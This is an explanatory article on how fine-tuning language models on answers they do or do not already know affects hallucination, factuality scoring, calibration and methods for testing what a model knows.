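# Training Language Models on Answers They Do or Do Not Know: Effects on Factual Accuracy

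## What does it mean for a training answer to match what a model knows?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT in two broad phases. They train it first on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, style and many facts, and then on examples of good answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model did not learn in the first phase. A number of researchers argue that such answers do harm even when they are correct, because they teach the model to make confident statements whether or not it knows the facts. If these researchers are right, developers should fit the example answers to what the model already knows. The idea is hard to test, partly because researchers use "know", "grounded" and "hallucination" in several senses.

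### From base model to assistant

The first phase is pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a text. Olmo 3, a family of models with published data and code for every stage, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation. Lambert (2025) gives this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training.

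Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the answer tokens count toward the loss. Each update makes the example's wording a little more probable, including any claims the model had no basis for.

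In preference training, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training moves the model towards the better one. Some developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons and then optimize the assistant against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct. Olmo 3 Instruct went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The leading developers now run many more rounds, according to Lambert, and some train specialist models to act as teachers for the final one.

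The example answers used to come mostly from people. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, learned from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Two years later, Tülu 3, an open recipe, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Other models can also write preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers and another with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Some answers also depend on search. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in which a program checks draft claims against Wikipedia passages and a second model writes the training answer from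 the claims that pass.

A much larger model, a model with a search engine, or a person with a reference book can write answers containing facts that the model in training has never learned.

### Known, true and supported

Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its own weights, without looking anything up. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the model's answers, using imperfect methods. Most then classify each fact as either known or unknown, although a model may recall a fact under one phrasing of a question and miss it under another.

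A knowledge-grounded target is a training answer whose factual claims the base model already knows. To check an answer, researchers split it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense alone. "He has appeared in numerous films" fails because nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is. Becker and colleagues, who call such answers "knowledge-aligned", require the base model to know every claim in the answer that the prompt does not already supply. They also count facts that an answer relies on without stating, such as the syllable pattern needed to write a haiku.

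A short training answer about Maja Jager, a Danish archer little known outside her sport, might read: "Maja Jager is an archer. She beat Xu Jing in the final of the 2013 World Championships. Her birthplace is Copenhagen. She competed at the 2016 Olympics." Two of these claims are wrong. Suppose someone asks an imaginary base model a question about each claim several times.

| Claim in the training answer | Is it true? | What the base model answers | Case |
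|---|---|---|---|
| Jager is an archer | Yes | Archer, every time | True and known |
| She beat Xu Jing in the 2013 final | Yes | A different opponent each time | True and unknown |
| Her birthplace is Copenhagen | No, it is Nørre Broby | Copenhagen, every time | False and believed |
| She competed at the 2016 Olympics | No, she lost in qualifying | Yes and no, about equally often | False and not believed |

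The claims about archery and Copenhagen are grounded for this model because it would have given those answers anyway. The claims about Xu Jing and the Olympics are ungrounded. A fact-checker would instead accept the claims about archery and Xu Jing and reject the other two. The model "knows" the Copenhagen claim in the sense that the claim matches its memory, which is what matters for the argument about training, although in everyday English nobody can know a falsehood. Training on that claim would reinforce an error, but it would not push the model to state something it has no basis for.

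Real training data contain the same mismatch. In one example, a volunteer correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Becker and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, five questions about the figure and sampled two answers to each. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy together, so the model had stored a correct number but attached it to the wrong quantity. The volunteer's answer is therefore ungrounded for this model even though it is true, and a wrong answer of 27% would have been grounded.

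The dark-matter answer comes from a set of 3,467 crowd-written answers, which average 18.5 claims each. By the same test, about a fifth of the claims that call for factual knowledge were unknown to Qwen3-4B-Base. Because one unknown claim makes an answer ungrounded, only about a third of the answers had no claims to remove. These figures are rough because the test makes mistakes in both directions.

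Much of the literature uses "grounded" in another sense, for a statement that a supplied or retrieved document supports. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's text or instructions. A model that accurately summarizes a mistaken article is faithful to the article but repeats its factual error. Neither category depends on what the base model has in its weights.

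The difference matters to anyone who prepares training data. An annotator might write about Maja Jager with an encyclopedia open and be able to cite a source for every sentence. If the training prompt contains only "Tell me about Maja Jager", the model has to produce Xu Jing's name from its weights, without the annotator's source. If the prompt also includes the encyclopedia article, the model can copy the name. The same well-sourced sentence can therefore require facts the model doesn't know in one training example but not in another.

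### Fabrication and factual forgetting

The base model in the table is imaginary, but a real one did worse. Becker and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base ordinary SFT on the crowd-written answers and then asked it for a biography of Jager. It described an invented Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and appeared at Eurovision. The automatic fact-checker marked 21 of the 22 claims as false. The base model had probably never learned who Jager is. If so, this is fabrication, which means giving a false answer, stated as fact, to a question whose answer the model never knew.

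Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use "hallucination" differently, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They call the process factual forgetting and explicitly distinguish it from errors due to gaps in pretraining. In one of their experiments, teaching a model to place invented cities with realistic names in various countries damaged its ability to say where real cities are, and it began to make mistakes about cities it had known, such as Milan.

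Forgetting and fabrication call for different measurements. Kaplan and colleagues sort questions by how reliably the base model answers them and keep only the extremes. They train the model on some known facts and some unknown ones, and hold out a further set of known facts. They use accuracy on the known training facts to check whether the model has learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the unknown ones to measure how many new facts it has taken in. They use the held-out facts to detect forgetting. The base model answered all of those questions reliably, so a fall in accuracy means that the model has lost access to something it knew, and fabrication cannot appear on that set.

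Scores for long biographies mix the two. When a fine-tuned model gets an obscure person's birthplace wrong, it may have forgotten the town or it may never have known it, and the score is the same either way unless someone questioned the base model beforehand. A training method could therefore do well in one kind of experiment and make no difference in the other. Protecting stored facts, for example, does nothing for a person who was never among them. (A further complication is that Alansari and Luqman use "factual fabrication" for any claim that nobody can verify against real-world information, regardless of what the model once knew.)

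### Scoring factual accuracy

The simplest measure is accuracy in closed-book question answering, where the model answers short factual questions without documents or search. The score is the share it answers correctly. This measure suits questions with one short answer, such as the capital of a country.

Longer answers mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore score the claims one by one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) gives the two steps as atomic fact generation, which splits an answer into claims, and atomic fact validation, which checks each claim against a chosen reference source. For a single answer y, the score is

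f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. The score still measures support by one source and only indirectly measures truth. A true claim can fail because the person's page leaves it out.

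Suppose a model's answer about Jager consists of the four claims in the table. Two are true, and if the source confirms both, the answer scores 50%. The model's second answer, about someone else, makes ten claims, of which the source supports one, so it scores 10%. The FActScore is the average of the two, 30%. If the model instead declines the second question, the original rule leaves the refusal out of the average. The FActScore then rises to 50%, even though the user gets two supported claims instead of three. Becker and colleagues treat a refusal as fully supported, which would raise the score to 75%.

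A factuality score therefore needs a measure of coverage alongside it, such as the number of correct claims or answers the model still gives. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims per answer. Two open models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had FActScores of around 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per answer and Vicuna 46. An average Vicuna answer thus had about 18 supported claims and 28 unsupported ones, compared with about 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

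Short questions have the same problem. Say a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After further training, it answers "I don't know" to 40 of the 100, including ten it used to get right (over-refusals). Its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 60% to 83%, but the number of correct answers falls from 60 to 50.

How refusals are scored can change how large an improvement looks. Becker and colleagues compared a model trained with ordinary SFT to one trained on answers from which they had removed the claims that the base model could not recall. On 500 biographies, the first model had a FActScore of 34% and the second 76%. But the second model declined 252 of the 500 requests and made 2,561 supported claims, while the first declined 4 and made 5,061. Leaving refusals out of the average, as Min and colleagues do, reduces the gain from 42 points to about 19. Part of the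 remaining gain arises because the second model mostly declined requests about people whom the first got badly wrong. For the 248 people whom both models described, 49% of the first model's checked claims were true, compared with 56% of the second's.

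## Why would imitating correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, which robotics researchers call behavior cloning. The model learns to copy what a demonstrator (a person or a larger model) wrote, but it doesn't gain the demonstrator's knowledge. The argument against ungrounded answers starts from this difference in knowledge.

AI safety researchers had applied the point to language models by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Imagine a model that learns customer service from chat transcripts. The human agents had each customer's record open on another screen, so they wrote "Your parcel is in Leeds" without asking anything. The transcripts don't show the screen. A model that imitates these agents will ask for the record as rarely as they did, and it has to fill in the town from its general sense of where parcels tend to be. If h is the hidden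 information and x is the reply, the model's distribution over replies is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing a reply from P(x) gives the same result as drawing a value of h according to its probability and then writing what someone who had seen that value would write. In effect, the model guesses a town and then names it as firmly as someone who had looked it up, so readers can't tell from the reply that it was a guess.

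If the agents couldn't see the record but the model can, the mismatch is reversed, and the model will learn to ask for details it already has and to give vaguer answers than it could. This is usually less dangerous, though it can lead developers to underrate the model, and one model can have both faults in different subjects. Differences in skill have a similar effect. A model will use a calculator too seldom if it is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators, and too often if it is better.

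John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. If they also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and "Solo" is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer without having stored the fact, even though the training answer is correct. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, as Alpaca did, because the small model has stored fewer facts.

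Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and narrowed it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. This excludes summarizing a supplied text, which contains the facts, and writing fiction, which needs none. Training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have two effects. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which does no harm but little good. Or it may generalize, as developers want it to, and learn to make up answers to other questions too. Goldberg also argued that a model that imitates GPT's refusals may have the reverse problem and decline questions that it could have answered but GPT could not.

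The argument has four steps:

1. The demonstrator knows, or can look up, facts that the model has not stored.
2. The loss falls when the model gives the demonstrator's answer more probability, whether or not the model had any basis for it.
3. When a fact is unknown, nothing in the weights picks out the right answer, but the examples make it clear what kind of answer should follow.
4. The model therefore lowers its loss by producing an answer of the right kind, and it does the same with new questions.

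Demonstrators know things the model doesn't, and the loss has no term for what the model knew beforehand. The effect of training on an unknown fact is less clear, since the model could simply learn it. A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that Schulman's picture assumes light fine-tuning, which changes only how the model accesses its stored facts. If training updates every weight, the Han Solo example should add "Solo" to those facts, just as pretraining would. Models can learn facts this way, but *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that they do so much more slowly than they learn examples that agree with what they know. The habit of supplying a film's title also carries over to questions about other films, where knowing the first title is no help.

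Another reader pointed out that InstructGPT's developers had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base model. But they counted invented details in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts, so Goldberg's argument doesn't apply.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave "an answer of the right kind" a mathematical form. They call a training example unfamiliar if the base model does badly on its question. Let D_unf be the set of unfamiliar examples, each with a prompt xᵢ and a target sᵢ, and let L be the loss. If the model can't connect these prompts to their answers, the best it can do is settle on one distribution over answers, P(y), and use it every time:

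P_unf(y) = the P(y) that minimizes Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over D_unf

Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". The loss on the right doesn't contain the prompt xᵢ, so the guess is the same for every question.

For SFT the solution is simple. The loss on one example is −log P(sᵢ). If there are n unfamiliar examples and a share q(y) of them has the answer y, the total loss is

−n Σ q(y) log P(y) = n [H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)]

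The entropy H(q) measures how varied the answers are and doesn't depend on the model. KL(q ‖ P) measures how far the model's distribution is from q and is zero only when the two are identical. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 questions about people's birthplaces, each with the correct answer, and already knows 600 of the answers. On those 600, it learns to state the town it has stored. Of the other 400 people, 80 come from London, 60 from New York, 40 from Paris, 20 from Chicago, and 200 from 200 different small towns. If the names give no clue to the birthplace, the model minimizes its average loss on these 400 questions by giving London a probability of 20%, New York 15%, Paris 10%, Chicago 5%, and each small town 0.25%. The loss is then 3.98 (using natural logarithms), compared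 with 5.32 if all 204 places were equally likely. "I don't know" gets no probability because it is not among the 400 answers. If the model gave it half the probability, every town would become half as likely and the average loss would rise to 4.68.

Now ask the model about 1,000 new people with the same mix of origins, of whom it again knows 600. If it draws towns from the blind guess for the other 400, it will be right about 30 times and wrong about 370 times. (If it always gives its likeliest answer, it says "London" 400 times and is right about 80 times.) Different training labels would have led to different behavior:

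| Labels in the training data | 600 people the model knows | 400 people it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct town for everyone | 600 right | 30 right, 370 wrong |
| "I don't know" for the 400 unknown people | 600 right | 400 "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for 400 people chosen at random | 360 right, 240 "I don't know" | 18 right, 222 wrong, 160 "I don't know" |

If a developer drops the 400 unknown people from the training data, the formula doesn't predict what the model will say about people it doesn't know. The sum has no terms, so every distribution fits equally well, and the model's answers about these people depend on its pretraining and on what it learns from the 600 known answers.

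The formula also describes an extreme case, since most prompts contain some clue to the answer. A Scandinavian name makes a Scandinavian town more likely, so the model's guess is more plausible but still not reliable. When Becker and colleagues asked for a biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the model described a Swedish singer, which looks like this kind of guess. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that partly familiar questions, which are common in practice, need a more detailed explanation.

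A model also learns from its training answers how much detail to give, even when it has to guess the details. In an illustration from Kang and colleagues, the training data include a detailed answer about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a car in Britain. After training on answers like that, the model described Edith Wilson as Lyndon Johnson's wife and as first lady from 1958 to 1962, though she was married to Woodrow Wilson. After training on answers that left out the unfamiliar details, it said only, correctly, that she was a former first lady.

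### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023. They varied only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. They then tested the resulting models on new questions of the same type, sorted by how unfamiliar the questions were to the base model.

Their multiple-choice experiment used MMLU, an exam with four options per question, A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half the training questions were familiar and half were not. In one model's training data, the answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other's, the familiar answers were also spread evenly, but the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar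 test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward 25% for each letter, while the second moved toward 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

One experiment tested short written answers using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. One model was trained to give the correct answer to every training question. On new questions, it was mostly right about familiar subjects and more often wrong as the subjects became less familiar. Another model was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar.

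Kang and colleagues trained a third model to test whether the second had declined more often simply because it had seen the phrase so many times. The third model saw the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were attached to questions at random. It also declined some questions, but no more often when they were unfamiliar. The second model therefore learned to decline unfamiliar questions because its training paired the phrase with such questions. This also implies that the base model has some internal signal of what it knows, because without one it couldn't have learned to decline the right questions among those it had never seen.

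This is good evidence that unfamiliar training answers shape what a model says when it doesn't know, but it is weaker evidence that training on correct answers the model doesn't know causes it to make things up. By definition, the base model already did badly on the unfamiliar questions, so the model trained only on correct answers may have kept guessing as before. To measure any added harm, Kang and colleagues would have needed a model trained only on familiar questions. They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so their results don't establish what happens when training updates every weight.

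The pattern also held for another base model, Mistral 7B, and Kang and colleagues saw the same tendency in reinforcement learning and in reward models. Kaplan and colleagues propose instead that some errors after fine-tuning occur because new facts interfere with stored ones.

### Calibrated but still wrong

A theoretical objection to this is that more training with log loss on correct answers should not make a model overconfident. Log loss, the −log P used in both pretraining and SFT, penalizes confident mistakes heavily and so pushes a model toward calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, they are correct 80% of the time.

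Schulman had made much of the same point in an earlier interview on the podcast TalkRL. He said that models are generally well calibrated about the next token as a direct result of the training objective. It was still an open question whether this calibration extends to whole answers, but he thought the models had the information they needed.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models' calibration often does extend to the meaning of their answers. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step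 first.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by making its most likely answer slightly less likely on all those questions. Pretraining should already have found this easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Their claim that pretraining removes them is supported by the experiments but only partially proved.

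Since SFT uses the same loss, it should preserve calibration on this account. In one comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, a base model and a model with SFT alone were better calibrated than a model that had also gone through DPO. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the tuning dataset. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Instruction-tuned models often go through preference training as well, so these averages don't isolate the effect of SFT.

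SFT might spoil calibration despite the theory for at least two reasons. First, the theory concerns loss on new questions, and several passes over a small dataset can keep lowering the loss on the training answers after the loss on new questions has stopped falling. Second, the training answers may differ from those the model will need later. The Llama model that learned to split its guesses between B and C would be well calibrated on an exam built the same way, but its 50% confidence is too high on an ordinary exam, where each letter is correct about a quarter of the time.

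Even perfect calibration would not stop a model from stating falsehoods. The model in the birthplace example is calibrated because it gives London a probability of 20%, and London is right 20% of the time. But the user doesn't see that probability. The model draws one town, and if it draws London, it answers "Her birthplace is London", just as it would at 99%, because the training answers were all worded that way. The wording would convey doubt only if the training answers hedged where this particular model is unsure, and a demonstrator who knows the answer has no reason to hedge. For a calibrated model, "I don't know" is just another possible answer, and its probability depends on how often demonstrators gave it.

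Theory suggests that some of these errors come with calibration. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − calibration error

The misclassification rate is how often the model would err if it had to sort valid statements from invalid ones. When calibration error is close to zero, as it should in theory be after pretraining, a model that sorts badly must also produce false statements. Kalai's *When calibration goes awry* relates the rate to the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. The estimate is small for references to academic papers, a notorious source of hallucinations, so calibration doesn't explain those errors.

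Base models therefore make things up before any fine-tuning, and SFT can reduce or reinforce this tendency. The forum post *Why do LLMs hallucinate* gives an example in which it seems to have decreased. When prompted for the president of Russia in 2080, the Llama 3 base model named Sergei Ivanov, while the instruction-tuned version answered that it didn't know.

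## How can we tell whether a model knows a fact?

The blind-guess argument applies only to answers the model doesn't know, so anyone testing it or acting on it must first sort training answers into known and unknown. Researchers do this by asking the base model questions, or by measuring the probability it assigns to a statement, and then choosing a cutoff. Different tests can give different results for the same fact.

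### One question, 170 answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a test that uses short questions with one right answer. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset with templates such as "Where was X born?", and asked them of PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023.

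Each prompt starts with four solved examples of the same type, so that the base model answers the question. The choice of examples affects the answer, so SliCK uses ten random sets of four. For each set, the model gives one greedy answer, picking the most likely token at every step (a temperature of 0), and 16 answers sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). Each question therefore gets 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers. P(T=0) is the share of greedy answers that are correct, and P(T>0) is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

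| Category | Condition | Question (right answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P(T=0) = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P(T=0) < 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | P(T=0) = 0 and P(T>0) > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
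| Unknown | P(T=0) = 0 and P(T>0) = 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

About 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. These categories predicted the model's later accuracy well. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of all four, the model correctly answered 98% of new HighlyKnown questions, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown ones.

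SliCK accepts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly. If the reference is "Hubbard County", for example, "Minnesota", the state that contains it, would count as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were more or less specific than the reference.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. But the answers about Scott McGrew look like a list of common occupations, and one of them is likely to be right in 160 tries. In the birthplace example, the model guesses London, New York, Paris or Chicago half the time when asked about 400 strangers. In 160 samples per person, it will almost certainly name all four cities. The birthplaces of the 200 people who come from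 those cities would then count as known, and those of the 80 Londoners would even count as HighlyKnown, because the greedy answer is always "London".

A model can also judge an answer instead of producing one. In the P(True) method, introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, researchers give the model a question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues had models check their own answers this way, but the method works equally well on the reference answer.

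Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with P(True) using the questions each method labelled unknown. If the label is right, the model should still fail those questions after fine-tuning. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the ones chosen by P(True). SliCK did worse with fewer than ten sets of examples. The comparison was preliminary and used only one model. It also gave SliCK some advantage, because SliCK and the test after fine-tuning both measure whether a model can produce an answer, while P(True) measures whether it recognizes one.

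### Claims inside longer answers

A long training answer contains many claims but has no separate question to test each one. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) sorted these claims using claim-conditioned probability. Fadeeva and colleagues developed this measure in 2024 to find doubtful statements in a model's output. It uses the probabilities the model gives to each word of a claim and to the alternatives to that word.

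Imagine that the text so far is "Maja Jager was born in" and the next word is "Copenhagen". The model gives Copenhagen 30%, Aarhus 10% and 1991 60%. A year would turn the sentence into a different kind of claim, so the method ignores it and compares only the towns. Copenhagen scores 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%. In general,

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product, over its words, of S ÷ (S + C)

where S is the probability of words that keep the meaning the same and C is the probability of words that would contradict it.

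Wu and colleagues scored the claims in their training answers with Llama 3.1 8B. They called the quarter with the highest scores uncertain and the rest certain. This cutoff is relative, so a quarter of the claims counts as uncertain no matter how much the model knows.

Becker and colleagues object that the measure is sensitive to a claim's phrasing and its position in the answer. An earlier sentence may have narrowed down the options, which makes the claim look better known than it is. The measure also compares alternatives one word at a time, so it gives a low score when the model would have worded the whole sentence differently. Wu and colleagues found that the scores were only loosely related to truth. Even the best cutoff separated true claims from false ones with about 62% accuracy, where chance would give 50%. That is low, even though a perfect test of knowledge would also fall short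 of 100% because a model can be certain of a falsehood.

Becker and colleagues' own test turns each claim back into questions. Another model, GPT-5 mini, writes five questions about the claim that make sense without the original answer. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5 mini then labels each of the ten answers according to whether it entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. A question is entailing if at least one of its two answers entails the claim, and contradicting if at least one contradicts it. It can be both. The claim counts as known if

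number of entailing questions ≥ 2, and number of contradicting questions ≤ 2

The first condition guards against a question that gives the answer away. The second allows for vague questions, which can have several valid answers.

One volunteer wrote that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Becker and colleagues tested this claim on Qwen3-4B-Base with five questions, and seven of the model's ten answers entailed it. The other three named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin), each in reply to a different question. Every question had at least one answer that entailed the claim, but three also had one that contradicted it. At most two questions may have a contradicting answer, so the claim counted as unknown. It would have passed if two of the wrong answers had been to the same question.

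The questions also did not target the only new information in the claim, which was the year. The volunteer had already named Warsaw as the capital, and that claim had passed. Nine of the ten answers gave the year correctly. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four entailing answers and six unrelated ones because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

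Such cases are a minority of the 8,199 claims that the test rejected. About 5% had at least six entailing answers. Another 19% had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers entailed them. One claim in this second group was about what large language models do. The base model mostly answered "language model", and GPT-5 mini labelled those answers unrelated because they left out "large".

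The choice of cutoff has a larger effect. For the same factual claims, the share that counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 79% to 85% when Becker and colleagues ignored contradictions, and fell to 54% when they required three questions for which both answers entailed the claim.

### Stored but out of reach

SliCK and the recall test count a fact as known if the model can state it. A model may also have a fact in its weights and fail to produce it. To look for such hidden knowledge, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

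K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K depends on where the scores come from. Some scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or P(True). Others use its internal activations. For these, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. They trained it on separate questions so that it couldn't learn the test facts.

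For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
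| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would nearly always say BMW, yet the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe detected more knowledge than any output-based score for every model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, which fits the idea that models recognize more than they can produce.

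For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had never produced it. SliCK, with its 170 tries, would almost certainly classify these facts as unknown. The 9% may be somewhat too high, because the reference answer was the only candidate in these cases that the model hadn't generated, and the probe may have detected that difference.

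Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same gap without access to a model's internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models in two ways, collecting eight answers to each question. In the first test, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if most of the model's answers are right in either version. In the second test, the model gets four questions without the text. Two ask in the direction of the original sentence ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The model counts as knowing the fact only if most of its answers to each of the four questions are right.

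GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two easy tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four harder ones. The definitions don't explain why the gap varies so much with how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. Reversing the question also made recall harder for most models, though not when they could choose from a list of answers.

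Smaller models lack many facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 had not encoded 85% of the facts tested at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most experiments on fine-tuning and factual accuracy use models between these sizes, so their "unknown" facts probably include both facts the model never encoded and facts it encoded but can't recall.

Models that reason, writing intermediate text before the answer, can recover some facts that they have encoded but can't recall directly. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of these facts and at most a fifth of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning helps even with questions that take no logical steps to answer, such as where Oasis first played.

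In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with reasoning on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once, however many answers the researchers sampled. In some cases, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer.

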